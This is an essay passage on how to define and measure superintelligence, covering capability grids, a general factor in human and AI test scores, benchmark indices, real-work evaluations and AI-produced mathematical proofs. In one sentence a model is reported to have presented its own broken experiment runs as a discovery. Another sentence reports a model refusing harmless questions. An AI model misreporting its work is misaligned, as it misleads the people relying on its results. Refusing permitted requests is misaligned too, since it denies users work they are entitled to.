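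The grid clearly places Stockfish at the top performance level, but in the narrow column rather than the general one. Its placement of the calculator is less satisfactory. Morris and colleagues say that systems should be judged by what they can do, not how they do it. By that rule a calculator belongs next to Stockfish, since it beats everyone at arithmetic. But they put it at level 0 because they don't count it as AI, a reason unrelated to its performance.

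KataGo is also hard to place. It belongs in the top row if "better than all humans" refers to ordinary games, but not if the phrase is strict, because a single researcher can beat it nine times in ten. The top row also covers a huge range. A chess program rated 2900 would be better than every human, as is Stockfish at 3650, but Stockfish would take 98.7% of the points in a match between them. Because any margin over humans is enough for the top row, the grid sets a lower standard for superintelligence than Bostrom's definition, which says "greatly exceeds".

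The box of ten thousand programs would go in the narrow column, which is for a "clearly scoped task or set of tasks". A system in the general column must handle a wide range of tasks, including learning new skills. Morris and colleagues consider learning new skills essential because designers can't prepare a system in advance for every use people might find for it. So in their grid, adding more programs would not by itself make the box general.

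The grid has only two columns. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) reports that Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, object to this all-or-nothing treatment of breadth. They propose five levels based on how many tasks a system has mastered and how varied those tasks are. These levels can show progress from ten programs to ten thousand, which the DeepMind grid can't, but they have the same problem with counting tasks as Bostrom's "virtually all". Morris and colleagues expect that a general system would have to pass a very high percentage of a broad set of tests, probably short of 100%, but they don't name a figure.

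The follow-up by Burnell and colleagues replaces the columns with a profile showing the percentage of people a system outperforms in each of the ten faculties. People are represented by a representative sample of adults who have at least finished secondary school. The profile shows weaknesses that a single cell in a grid can hide. Like the grid, it can't show further improvement once a system outperforms the whole sample.

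Because the axes are separate, a system can also acquire its abilities in any order. Morris and colleagues think the order could matter a great deal for safety. Their example is a machine that becomes expert in chemical engineering before it is any good at ethical reasoning.

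## Whether abilities rise together

A machine's chances of mastering chemical engineering long before ethics depend on whether abilities tend to improve together. If they do, we can learn a lot about a system from one number, and a machine that overtook us in mathematics would probably overtake us in law and medicine soon afterwards. If they don't, engineers will have to build each ability separately, and machines could stay far ahead of us in some fields and behind us in others for a long time. Psychologists have studied the same question in people for more than a century, and their best-known answer is g, the general factor that Gould criticised.

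### How to extract a general factor

Suppose that five people take three tests, each with a maximum score of ten.

| | Vocabulary | Arithmetic | Puzzles | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ana | 2 | 4 | 6 | 12 |
| Ben | 4 | 6 | 2 | 12 |
| Cai | 6 | 2 | 4 | 12 |
| Dora | 8 | 8 | 8 | 24 |
| Eli | 10 | 10 | 10 | 30 |

In this group, a high score on one of the three tests tends to come with high scores on the other two. Correlation measures this tendency. It is 1 if two sets of scores rise together perfectly, 0 if they show no tendency to rise or fall together, and negative if one tends to fall as the other rises. Every pair of tests in the table has a correlation of 0.7.

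To extract a general factor, a statistician first rescales each test so that its average is 0 and its variance, a measure of how widely the scores spread, is 1. The three tests then have a total variance of 3. The statistician then finds the weighted sum of the three scores that varies most from person to person, with the squares of the weights adding up to 1. (Otherwise bigger weights alone would increase the variance.) In this example the best weights are equal, at about 0.58 each, and the weighted sum has a variance of 1 + 2 × 0.7 = 2.4. That is 80% of the total, so a statistician would say that this sum, called the first component, "explains" 80% of the variance.

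This method is principal component analysis. Factor analysis is similar but is designed to leave out whatever is specific to a single test. With either method, a high percentage is less impressive when there are few tests. If every pair of K tests has the same correlation r, the first component explains (1 + (K − 1)r)/K of the variance. That is still a third for three uncorrelated tests, and it is close to r when there are very many tests.

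*The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) reports that in people, the first component, g, typically explains 40–60% of the variance in test scores. Versions of g from different sets of tests correlate at more than 0.95, so g depends little on the choice of tests. It also predicts how well people do at school and at work.

Even when two abilities are strongly correlated, a person can be better at one than the other. In *We're Not Platonists, We've Just Learned The Bitter Lesson* (Astral Codex Ten, 2023), Alexander reports that verbal and mathematical scores on the SAT, the American college entrance test, correlate at 0.72, close to the 0.76 for the grip strength of people's two hands. He also reports that Garry Kasparov scored 135 on an IQ test. That score put a man selected only for chess in the top few per cent, but the best chess player in the world probably still had a lower IQ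 than some professors at the local university.

The table also illustrates Gould's warning against mistaking g for a thing in the head. If five copies of Eli took the three tests, every copy would get full marks, but the scores would have no variance and so there would be no general factor to extract. The factor also doesn't distinguish Ana, Ben and Cai, who get the same total from different strengths. A correlation across people doesn't imply that improving one ability in one person will improve another, just as gaining weight doesn't make an adult taller, even though tall people tend to weigh more than short people.

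### Correlation without a common cause

Krakauer separates "psychometric g", the statistical summary, from "psychological g", a single capacity that supposedly causes people to do well or badly on all the tests. Several theories accept the summary but reject the capacity. In 2006, the psychologist Han van der Maas and colleagues proposed one called mutualism, which suggests that abilities may start out unrelated and then help each other grow. A child with a large vocabulary learns more from arithmetic lessons, for example, and a child who reasons well can guess the meanings of more new words.

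A simplified version with two abilities shows how this produces a correlation. Let a and b be the levels that a person's two abilities would reach separately, and suppose that a and b are unrelated across the population and vary equally. Each point of one ability adds m points to the other, so the final levels are x = a + my and y = b + mx. Solving gives x = (a + mb)/(1 − m²) and y = (b + ma)/(1 − m²). Both final levels depend on both a and b, and their correlation is 2m/(1 + m²). If m is 0.3, the correlation is 0.55, even though nothing in the model corresponds to general intelligence.

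Whether psychologists ever find a common cause may not matter much for forecasting. If mutualism is true, nobody can raise g directly, but improving one ability will also improve the others to some extent. Whether such spillovers occur matters more, and a correlation between test scores can't settle that, because the correlation could also come from outside influences on every ability, such as schooling, nutrition or lead in the water.

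### Primates, mice and self-control

Pinker has a plausible reason for thinking that g is irrelevant to AI. In a 2022 exchange published by Aaronson, Pinker suggested that g probably measures "neural fitness", which includes how fast nerves carry signals and how much brain tissue a person has. Software has no nerves, so he thought it made no sense to ask for the IQ of GPT-3. Alexander cites studies of other animals and the progress of AI models as evidence against the idea that g is a quirk of humans.

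One of the animal studies he cites is *The evolution of primate general and cultural intelligence* (2011), by the biologists Simon Reader, Yfke Hager and Kevin Laland. They searched the scientific literature on 62 primate species for reports of five kinds of behaviour: inventing something new, learning from others, using tools, deceiving others, and getting at hidden food, such as insects under bark. Scientists have watched chimpanzees far more than most monkeys, so the researchers corrected the counts for how much each species had been studied. Species that scored high on one measure tended to score high on the others, and a single component explained about 65% of the variance in the five measures. Species that scored high on this component also tended to have larger brains and to do better at learning tasks in captivity.

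This is evidence that abilities rise together across primate species, but it comes from reports of behaviour in different habitats rather than from giving every species the same tests. Some measures also overlap, so a single habit can raise two scores. For example, a chimpanzee that fishes for termites with a stick is both using a tool and getting at hidden food.

The other study is weaker support than Alexander suggests. He writes that Evan MacLean and colleagues "extended something similar to birds". Their 2014 paper, *The Evolution of Self-Control*, tested 36 species, from birds and rodents to elephants and apes, on one or both of two self-control tasks. In one, an animal learned to take food from the open end of an opaque cylinder, then had to do the same with a transparent one instead of reaching straight for the food and bumping into the side. In the other, an experimenter repeatedly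 hid food in one place and then moved it to another in full view, and the animal had to avoid searching the old place. Species with larger brains did better. But two tests of self-control can't show whether animals with more self-control also have better memories or make better tools, so this study didn't test for a general factor.

Alexander also says that psychologists have found something like g in rats, though the evidence Krakauer cites is from mice. In 2003, Louis Matzel and colleagues gave 56 mice five learning tasks, including finding their way through water and avoiding a bright light or loud noise, and one factor explained 38% of the variance. That is less than in people, and in a principal component analysis the first component would explain 20% even if the five tasks were unrelated. Still, all the mice took the same tests, so this result is cleaner than the one for primates.

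Abilities seem to go together within some species and across primates. These animals have brains made of similar cells in similar arrangements, so a healthier or larger brain could plausibly improve many abilities. This pattern does not show what to expect of machines, and there are exceptions even among animals, such as the squirrel's memory for acorns.

### One factor in AI models

Researchers can apply the same statistics to AI by treating each model as a test-taker. In an early attempt in 2023, Ryan Burnell and colleagues analysed 29 language models on 27 tasks and found three factors, which the *ADELE technical blog* lists as reasoning, comprehension and language modelling. Soon afterwards, Ilić and Gignac (2023), in *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*, found one general factor that explained 66% of the variance. The two results can both be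 right, because human abilities also fall into several broad groups that correlate with one another, and psychologists place g above those groups in a hierarchy.

Ilić and Gignac gave two reasons why the factor might be stronger in AI models than in people. Models don't get tired or lose concentration during a test, so their scores contain less random error. And the tests they took may have been more alike than the ones psychologists give to people, which would exaggerate the factor's strength. Ilić and Gignac also preferred to call it a factor of achievement, not intelligence, because the tests mostly measured what the models had learned.

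Later studies found even stronger factors. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) analysed 156 models on ten widely used tests and found that one factor explained 75% of the variance. Krakauer found 90% among 19 models with complete results on five tests of knowledge, mathematics, programming and science. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* used a wider collection of tests and put the figure at about half.

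| Study | Who or what took the tests | Number of tests or measures | Variance explained by the first factor or component |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Typical human studies | People | Varies | 40–60% |
| Matzel and colleagues | 56 mice | 5 | 38% |
| Reader and colleagues | 62 primate species | 5 | About 65% |
| Ilić and Gignac | 591 AI models | 12 | 66% |
| *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* | 156 AI models | 10 | 75% |
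| Krakauer | 19 AI models | 5 | 90% |
| Epoch AI | AI models with at least eight scores | Up to 39 | About half |

These percentages aren't strictly comparable, because the researchers used different methods and very different numbers of tests. But every study of AI models in the table found a strong general factor. This factor comes from differences between models rather than between people, so Pinker may still be right that human g has nothing to do with AI.

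### Epoch's index and what it leaves out

Epoch turned this regularity into the Epoch Capabilities Index, which now combines 41 tests, according to Epoch AI. Its method, which *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) describes, assigns one capability number C to each model and one difficulty number D to each test. The model's expected score on the test is

1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D))),

where a is a number that depends on how sharply scores on that test rise with capability. A model whose capability equals the test's difficulty should get 50%. The formula has the same shape as the one for chess ratings, with the test in place of the opponent. A computer then searches for the numbers that best fit all the known results. This makes it possible to compare two models that never took the same test, as long as other models link them. An old model might have taken only easy tests and a new one only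 hard tests, but models in between took both.

Epoch AI found that a model's index was usually a good guide to its score on any particular test. This is evidence that a single ability underlies the scores, because the index would be a poor guide if the tests had little to do with one another. The estimated capabilities also rose in a fairly straight line over time, although the method did not use the models' release dates. The existence of the index is not itself evidence of a single ability, because the method gives every model a single number by design.

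After removing the general component, Greg Burnham of Epoch found a second, much smaller one that was only borderline significant. Models that scored high on it were good at operating computers and completing office tasks, but comparatively bad at vision and the hardest mathematics. Burnham named it "Claudiness" because the five highest-scoring models were all Anthropic's and the five lowest were all OpenAI's. Anthropic's priorities may have produced this pattern, since the company is known to be interested in programs that write code and carry out tasks.

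Newer models with similar overall scores also differ in particular abilities. Lee, in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, gives GPT-6 Astra an overall index of 166 and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 an index of 164. Astra scores a record 170 on mathematics, but Fable 5.1 leads on software engineering by 167 to 164. Small overall gaps aren't very reliable, since Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, put Fable 5.1 at 166 in October. Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, ranked Astra's successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, first overall on 206 professional tasks but also called it bad at software engineering.

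### One ability or many projects

Burnham offered two explanations for the large common component. In what he called the "deep" world, a single underlying ability determines how well a model does at tasks that look unrelated, so a company that improves that ability gets better results on all of them. In the "contingent" world, there are many separate abilities, and models improve at all of them because customers want this and companies work on each one. Benchmark scores would look much the same in both worlds.

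Pinker's picture of AI is close to the contingent world. He attributed AI's successes to engineers working on each particular problem, not to their having built something with a high IQ. Alexander argues for a picture closer to the deep world. He says the models that are best at translating languages are also best at writing sonnets and forecasting political events, often even though nobody tried to train them in those extra skills.

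If he is right about the training, this is much better evidence than a correlation, because improvement in a skill that nobody worked on must come from something other than work on that skill. For example, developers trained early language models to predict the next word of ordinary web text, and the models began to outperform programs designed for particular language tasks. Astral Codex Ten connects this with computer scientist Richard Sutton's "bitter lesson", that adding computing power and data to a general method has repeatedly worked better than building in human expertise.

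It is harder to say how much of the recent improvement is of this kind. Companies now spend heavily on specialised training, such as simulated workplaces where a model can practise one profession's tasks, and they don't publish everything they train on. A model that gets better at contract law may have generalised from other reasoning or practised on thousands of contracts. Epoch AI thinks the Claudiness component is slight evidence for the contingent world, because Anthropic's work on coding did not make its models exceptional at advanced mathematics.

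Burnham suggests finding an unusual task that developers have not trained models for, and testing whether more generally capable models do better at it. One candidate is the strategy game Slay the Spire. Mantell and Stewart report that in six months the best models went from struggling to beat it to winning over 90% of runs at the basic difficulty. This would be impressive generalisation if no company had trained its models on the game, but outsiders can't easily check whether any did.

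Broad superhuman ability could arise in either world, but for different reasons. In the deep world, a company that wanted only a superb programmer might also get a superb negotiator. In the contingent world, the company would have to pay for the negotiator separately, but it might still do so, because companies have a lot of money and want to sell to many kinds of customer. Burnham sees no limit in principle to training models on everything, but he expects each improvement to cost something.

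### What release dates can explain

Part of the correlation between tests comes from comparing old models with new ones. GPT-2, from 2019, is worse than any leading 2025 model at nearly everything, so including both raises the correlation between almost any two tests. Suppose that scores on two otherwise unrelated tests each rise by one point a year, and that every model's score on each test also has a random part with a variance of 1. For models spread evenly over six years, the variance due to release dates is 6²/12 = 3, and the correlation between the tests is 3/(3 + 1) = 0.75. For models from a single year, the variance due to release dates is only 1/12, and the correlation falls to about 0.08.

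Epoch AI found a typical correlation of 0.73 between scores on different tests, and warns that the range of the models' release dates strongly affects such correlations. Tests from different categories, such as coding and mathematics, agreed almost as well (0.68) as tests from the same category (0.79). The agreement could reflect a single ability that matters most, or it could come mostly from newer models being better at everything.

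Krakauer's results over time fit this explanation too. The first component explained 92% of the variance among eight models from the year to March 2024, 80% among seven from the following months, and 64% among four from after September 2024. Krakauer interprets the fall as a sign that models have become more specialised, particularly since companies began training them to reason at length. But he acknowledges that four models are too few to tell. The differences among four models always fit into three components, so the first must explain at least a third of the variance even if the scores are random. The older tests had also become so easy that the models' scores differed little. In the same way, height matters a lot to how well people in general play basketball, but much less among professionals, nearly all of whom are tall.

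But later models are better because companies used more computing power, more data and better methods. If more computing power improves mathematics, translation and programming together, their correlation has a shared cause, unlike the one between Gould's turtle and the price of cheese. Somebody who bought more computers would then get a model that is better at all three, which is close to what Alexander's argument requires.

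The choice of tests and training data is a bigger problem. Most AI tests use questions that computers can mark easily, and companies know the popular tests and try to do well on them. If they train for all the popular tests at once, scores will rise together even if no ability carries over from one to another, and skills outside the tests could lag behind. Testers also tend to publicise tasks that current models do badly on, which can make progress look slower.

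I think the numbers establish a broad rise in tested abilities, but we can infer little from them about how much an ability that nobody tests or trains would also improve.

### Easy questions and real work

In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues at Google (2026) looked for weaknesses that popular tests miss. They wrote questions that most people find easy, such as how many mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. They kept a question only if at least one of five AI models got it wrong at least once in four tries and at least three of four people got it right. They then wrote three close variants of each question, making 136 groups of four. To pass a group on the strictest score, a model has to answer each question four times and get all 16 answers right.

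GPT-6.2 Astra scored highest, with 97.8% on a single try and 92.4% on the strict score, which requires 16 correct answers in a row. Claude Fable 5.2 scored 93.4% and 73.7%. If Astra's mistakes had been random, its strict score would have been about 70% (0.978^16). It was higher because Astra got a few questions wrong nearly every time and almost all the others right every time.

People got 90.8% of the original questions right, less than Astra's single-try score, even though Kelly and colleagues had removed the questions that people found hardest. The exam therefore does not show that people are better than AI at easy questions. People have no strict score because they were not given the variants or asked the same question four times. They did best on vision and worst on mathematics and following rules, while models did the reverse. Across 19 narrower types of question, the correlation between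 human and model accuracy was −0.64. The questions were not a fair sample, since the researchers wanted ones that models would fail, but the pattern suggests that a scale that fits models well may not fit people.

In the same study, giving Google's Gemini 4 Carbon more time to think before answering, with nothing else changed, raised its strict score for mathematics and rule-following from 55.1% to 97.5%. Its score on vision rose only from 66.8% to 69.9%. The best models tend to be good at both, but such uneven gains are hard to explain if both depend on just one underlying ability. More computing power during training might still improve both.

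Models' abilities are uneven in a different way on real jobs. In *We tried to automate Epoch* (October 2026), Hong, Burnham and Bye gave six models 11 tasks from Epoch's own work and marked the results as they would an employee's. GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.1 did best, each meeting 65% of the requirements on average. The models were better at clearly defined tasks, such as coding, than at ones that needed judgement. For example, Astra set up an experiment so badly that 22% of its runs could not produce an answer, then reported the failures as a discovery about the models it was testing.

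A month later, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested the two companies' newer models. They were nearly tied at the top of Epoch's index, but Fable 5.2 averaged 82% on the real tasks and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%. Neither met the standard for an employee on any task. On the exam of easy questions, Astra beat Fable by a slightly larger margin than Fable's lead on the real tasks. Some of that margin comes from Fable refusing harmless questions or running out of space, but without those failures it would still have scored only 76.9%. The index is therefore useful for telling a 2026 model from a 2023 one, but it is a poor guide to which of the two best models to choose for a particular job.

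The Remote Labor Index covers a wider range of work. It measures how often AI agents complete freelance projects, such as architectural drawings, animations and data analysis, at least as well as a paid professional did. The best agent scored 2.5% when the index appeared in October 2025. The Center for AI Safety later reported scores of 15.8% for Claude Fable 5, 8.3% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 6.3% for GPT-5.5 in *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. In November 2026, Anthropic reported 41.3% for Fable 5.2 and about 21% for GPT-6 Astra when it announced Fable 5.2. By then AI had proved the Riemann hypothesis, but the best agent still failed at most of these projects.

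These results count against the idea that a machine that surpasses us in one difficult field must already be near us in the rest, but they are weaker evidence that the weaknesses will last. The strict score for vision on Humanity's First Exam rose from 30.5% with Fable 5.1 to 62.4% with Fable 5.2. In Epoch's study, Hong and colleagues had to drop one task, making a basic chart, because Fable 5.1 could usually do it acceptably on the first attempt. A test that includes only tasks models still fail will show them failing even as the number of such tasks shrinks.

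## When a difference of degree becomes a difference in kind

If these weaknesses disappeared and a machine greatly exceeded people in virtually every domain, it would meet Bostrom's definition. But many people who fear superintelligence expect it to be "qualitatively" different from us as well, which can mean at least four things. The machine might solve problems that people could not solve in any amount of time. It might have thoughts that nobody could follow. A small improvement might push it past a threshold and have enormous effects, as some small change in our ancestors may have done. Or people might become unable to compete with it, which would change our position even if the machine only did familiar things faster and better.

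### With enough time and paper

In September 1998 Doug Bailey, a member of a futurists' mailing list, asked whether a superintelligence could achieve anything that billions of humans could not, given enough time and resources. Bostrom (1998) replied in *Ultimate Potential of SI versus HI/>HI* that in principle it could not.

His argument rests on work from the 1930s, when Alan Turing described a simple machine that follows a table of rules and proved that one such machine could imitate any other if given the other's rules. Most computer scientists believe that these machines can carry out any step-by-step procedure. A person with a pencil and enough paper can follow the rules too. So if a superintelligence runs on a computer, people could in principle work through its program by hand and get the same answers. Some problems, such as telling for any given program whether it will ever stop,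 are beyond every computer, including a superintelligent one.

The comparison with chimpanzees fails because a chimpanzee can't follow written rules, so it could never work through the operations of a human brain on paper, however long it lived. A person can follow such rules, and with unlimited time and paper could work through any computer program. If a difference in kind is one that extra time, memory and practice can't make up, then no program could differ in kind from that person.

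The physicist David Deutsch argued in his 2011 book *The Beginning of Infinity* that there could be no superhuman minds, only more automation of the kind of thinking we already do. He called people "universal explainers", meaning that they can understand anything that anyone can explain. In his view, a machine might think faster or remember more, but people could use computers to add speed and memory to their own thinking.

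Turing's result doesn't prove this, because following rules is different from understanding. In 1980 the philosopher John Searle imagined a man who knows no Chinese but answers questions in Chinese by following a rule book. Many philosophers dispute Searle's conclusion that computers don't understand anything, but almost everyone agrees that the man himself doesn't understand Chinese. Similarly, people who simulated a superintelligence by hand might have no idea what it was thinking about.

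They would also never finish. One of the mathematical results described below came from a session in which an AI model wrote 16 million tokens (words or pieces of words). Anthropic hasn't published the model's size, so this estimate assumes it was only as big as GPT-3, which has 175 billion parameters, and that each parameter requires two arithmetic operations per token. A person who did one operation every ten seconds would need about 110,000 years for one token and 1.8 trillion years for the session, more than a hundred times the age of the universe. If all eight billion people on Earth shared the work perfectly, it would still take about 220 years.

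To simulate a superintelligence, people would also need its program, just as anyone simulating Einstein in 1904 would have needed a description of his brain. They could search for the program by trying every possible one in turn, but that would take far longer than the simulation.

Bostrom didn't think the argument settled much in practice. A superintelligence might have so much processing power, and find better methods so quickly as a result, that "qualitatively superior" would be the least misleading description. He thought a gifted Roman child who grew up today could learn to do what we do, because our advantage over the Romans is mostly knowledge. But if one of us moved to an age of superintelligences, he thought, no amount of education would make that person their equal.

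### An Einstein at a thousand times the speed

Ernest Davis, a critic of Bostrom, argues in *Ethical Guidelines for A Superintelligence* (2014) that running faster only saves time. If one machine runs ten times as fast as another, the slower one can still do everything the faster one can, but it takes ten times as long.

Saving time can matter a great deal, though. During the First World War the mathematician Lewis Fry Richardson spent about six weeks calculating a six-hour weather forecast by hand, and it was badly wrong. He later estimated that it would take 64,000 people calculating together to keep up with the world's weather. Computers now use arithmetic that Richardson could have done himself, but they finish before the weather arrives, while the forecast is still useful.

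Aaronson proposed his sped-up Einstein to show that speed alone could produce something nearly everyone would call superintelligent. A simulation of Einstein's brain that ran a thousand times as fast and started with what physicists knew in 1904 would discover special relativity within hours and general relativity a few days later. Aaronson then adds simulations of John von Neumann, Jane Austen and others, and thousands of copies of each. He thinks they would run rings around us, "not exactly as we do around chimpanzees, but not exactly unlike it either".

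Pinker also objected that the number of possible theories grows exponentially with their complexity. If each additional element multiplies the number of theories by ten, a searcher who works a thousand times as fast can cover theories with only three more elements in the same time. He concluded that progress depends on looking in the right places, and therefore on "the quality of the intelligence, not just its raw speed". Aaronson answered that the simulated Einstein would have Einstein's talent for looking in the right places as well as the extra speed.

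Aaronson's answer is right, but Pinker's objection also supports his opponents' case. If looking in the right places matters as much as Pinker suggests, a machine that was better at it than Einstein could find theories that a faster Einstein would never reach. Bostrom's "quality superintelligence" would need this kind of advantage, and Pinker gives no reason to think that humans are as good at it as anything could be.

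In a comment on the exchange, Davis asked readers to imagine speeding up a mediocre scientist from 1910 who rejected relativity, atoms and Darwinian evolution. Davis expected thousands of mediocre papers and no breakthroughs. If that is right, Einstein had ideas that another trained person would not have had in a thousand years. Yet in principle the mediocre scientist could have worked through the operations of Einstein's brain on paper. So by the strict test of what a mind could do with unlimited time, two minds are alike even if one would never actually have the other's ideas.

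Davis also doubted that the faster Einstein would have gone on producing great physics. In *Einstein-Years*, the physicist who blogs as 4gravitons supports this doubt with Einstein's career. Einstein lived for 76 years and spent decades of them on a unified theory that failed. His background and interests suited the problems he solved but later led him to problems they didn't suit, which the blogger thinks mattered more than his age. Given a thousand years, he would probably still have stopped producing great work.

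But the blogger thinks a different version of Aaronson's argument works. Physicists produced the Standard Model, the theory of the known particles, over a century, which Einstein alone would not have done in the same time. A simulated community that kept producing new scientists with new interests would not get stuck as Einstein did. Running a thousand times as fast, it could do ten thousand years of thinking in a decade, though it would still have to wait for experiments. By the strict test, this is not a difference in kind, because human scientists could do the same thinking in ten thousand years, but that classification would be little help to people living alongside such a community.

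### Proofs that people can follow

A machine could also be beyond us if we couldn't follow its reasoning. The best evidence so far comes from the mathematics that AI systems produced in the autumn of 2026.

One result concerns two standard problems in computer science. The 3SUM problem is to decide whether any three numbers in a list of n add up to zero, and the textbook method takes about n² steps. The all-pairs shortest paths problem is to find the shortest route between every two points in a network of n points, and the textbook method takes about n³ steps. After decades without much improvement, many researchers assumed that nobody could lower the exponents 2 and 3, and they used this assumption to argue that many other problems were hard too.

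*Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP* (Alman and Vassilevska Williams, 2026) showed that the assumption was false by lowering the exponents to 1.9992 and 2.9995. The result has no practical use yet. Going by the exponents alone, the new method would halve the work for 3SUM only on a list of about 10^376 numbers, and the observable universe has about 10^80 atoms. But the result overturned a belief that a whole branch of the field had relied on.

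An AI model found the method after an Anthropic employee asked it to check and improve some cryptographic schemes that depended on a related problem being hard. The model instead found a faster way to solve the problem, with no human input during the session. In September, Anthropic shared the method with Alman and Vassilevska Williams, who had tried a similar approach and failed. They simplified and strengthened the method, and replaced one part with steps that were already known.

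Later in October, Karingula and Lovett (2026), in *A simplified proof of polynomial improvements for 3SUM and APSP*, published a simpler version with weaker exponents, which they developed with the help of AI agents. Its central trick takes only school algebra. The method has to compute a great many sums of the form p₁q₁ + p₂q₂. Choose any numbers x₁, x₂, y₁, y₂ and y₃, and let p₃ = 0 and q₃ = −q₁ − q₂. Then

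p₁q₁ + p₂q₂ = Σ [(x₁ + pⱼ)(yⱼ + qⱼ) + (x₂ − pⱼ)yⱼ] − (x₁ + x₂)(y₁ + y₂ + y₃),

where the sum runs over j = 1, 2 and 3. Anyone who multiplies out the right-hand side will see that everything else cancels.

The identity replaces two multiplications with seven, but the x's and y's can be anything, and a clever choice lets each of the six products inside the sum help with many different answers. In Karingula and Lovett's proof, each product helps with at least 81 answers, so each answer takes at most 1 + 6/81, or about 1.07, multiplications on average instead of two. Applying the trick repeatedly, and skipping answers that nobody needs, reduces the total number of multiplications. The identity comes from the mathematician Arnold Schönhage, and Don Coppersmith built on his work in 1982, so people had known the main ingredients for more than forty years.

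The solution to the invariant subspace problem is also short. When a globe spins, every point on its axis stays on the axis, so the axis is an "invariant subspace" of the rotation. In a space with finitely many dimensions and complex numbers as coordinates, every linear transformation leaves some line invariant. Mathematicians had wondered for decades whether something similar holds in the kind of infinite-dimensional space used in quantum mechanics. On 2 December, Anthropic published a five-page paper under Claude's name that constructs a transformation whose only invariant subspaces are the zero vector and the whole space.

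According to Matemáticas y sus fronteras' *¿Ha resuelto una inteligencia artificial el problema del subespacio invariante?* (2026), an internal model found the proof for the invariant subspace problem on 14 November. While working on it, the model had read a construction from an October OpenAI result on a more modest version of the problem. Anthropic's researchers then read and confirmed the argument and helped improve the writing. A proof checker also accepted the proof, although people still had to compare the formal statement with the one in the paper.

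Human experts had announced the opposite answer. In 2013 Carl Cowen and Eva Gallardo presented a proof that every such transformation has an invariant subspace, but withdrew it after finding a gap they couldn't fix. In 2023 Per Enflo, who had solved the problem for a more general kind of space, posted a paper that reached the same conclusion. So specialists can follow an argument that they might not have found in a lifetime.

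People have been able to follow other AI-assisted results too. *A partial digestion of the HRT counterexample* (Tao, 2026) works through one about a signal that fades over time. Most earlier results had suggested that copies of such a signal, shifted in time and pitch, could never cancel out exactly. Four mathematicians who used AI found a combination of twelve copies that does. They wrote the final arguments by hand and included a readable overview. Tao, who had once briefly tried the problem himself, could explain much of the idea within days.

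### Proofs that nobody has read

*The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (Yates, 2026) reports that Levent Alpöge, the Anthropic mathematician who produced the proof with Claude, released it as about 17 million lines of code for a proof checker. He published no paper to explain it. *Human Mathematicians Can't Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Landymore, 2026) puts its length at 60,000 pages; Alpöge's original figure of 250,000 turned out to be a joke. Reading 60,000 pages at twenty pages a day would take more than eight years.

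This is not good evidence that the proof contains ideas humans can't understand. Alpöge said he let it grow because he couldn't produce anything readable anyway, and he bets that most of it is unnecessary. Some human proofs also go unread. About a hundred mathematicians wrote the more than 10,000 pages that classify the finite simple groups, the basic building blocks of symmetry, and few people, if any, have read them all.

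Cohn (2026), in *The technical debt of AI-generated mathematics*, gives a human example of a proof that others can't follow. Other mathematicians have not been able to fully understand Shinichi Mochizuki's claimed proof of the abc conjecture, a famous problem about whole numbers. Cohn argues that even if it is right, it has had little of the impact it should have had. He finds current AI models much better at solving problems than at explaining the solutions, which are often cryptic and needlessly complicated. Human work often starts out that way too, but mathematicians try to tidy it up.

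Readers can fail to follow a proof because it is very long or badly explained, even when they could understand every idea in it. Nobody has yet pointed to an idea in an AI proof that people can't understand. With enough effort, experts can also make a difficult AI proof clear. One example is the proof of the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, a weaker relative of the Riemann hypothesis. Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026) reports that human experts had unpacked the proof, "unlike other recent AI proofs".

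People may not always be able to follow a model's proofs. Short proofs attract the most readers, so the ones people have understood so far are not a fair sample. People have also mostly studied the finished arguments rather than the searches that led to them. The session that produced the 3SUM result would take about 800 hours to read at an ordinary pace, and a reader who finished it still might not know why the model tried one idea before another. Current models also learned from human writing, so we would expect them to use human ideas. A later system that learned mostly from its own discoveries might use fewer of them.

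A superior mind's work is unusually easy to check in mathematics, because a proof consists of small steps that anyone with the training can verify. If a machine recommended a business strategy because of ten thousand weak clues, there might be no such steps to verify, even if the strategy was excellent. Chess players already face a mild version of this problem when Stockfish recommends a move. They can play out many of the continuations, but sometimes the only reason they can find for the move is that it worked in most of them.

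Even in mathematics, some provable statements have no manageable proof. If every provable statement had a proof shorter than a limit we could calculate from the statement's length, a computer could determine whether any statement is provable by trying all the proofs up to that limit. Turing and Alonzo Church showed that no computer can do this. Some statements that fit on a page must therefore have proofs too long for anyone to read, though some of those proofs may be short enough for a machine to handle.

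A more immediate problem is that understanding takes time. In *Scattered thoughts on how doing math feels these days*, the blogger dynomight (2026) estimates that AI makes him about 50% more productive at mathematics, although it often does in minutes what would take him hours. If AI made some steps instantaneous and left the rest unchanged, a 50% gain would mean that the instantaneous steps used to take a third of his time. Understanding the results is one of the steps that remain. He thinks mathematics could go a lot faster with a person still involved, but not as fast as it could without one. At that faster pace, people might be able to understand any given result but not have time to understand most of them.

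### Humans and chimpanzees

Humans and chimpanzees are the usual example of a small difference with enormous effects. Charles Darwin thought that the difference between human minds and those of the higher animals "certainly is one of degree and not of kind". In their 2008 paper *Darwin's Mistake*, the psychologists Derek Penn, Keith Holyoak and Daniel Povinelli argued that he was wrong.

Penn and colleagues agreed that other animals are good at noticing similarities and learning what follows what, but argued that only people can reason about relations between relations, independently of how things look. For example, a lock is to a key as a tin is to a tin opener, although a key doesn't look like a tin opener. Researchers had reported in the 1980s that a chimpanzee named Sarah could complete such analogies, but Penn and colleagues thought simpler strategies might explain her success. They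 believed the same gap separates people from other animals in understanding tools, causes and other minds, and that neither language nor culture alone can account for it.

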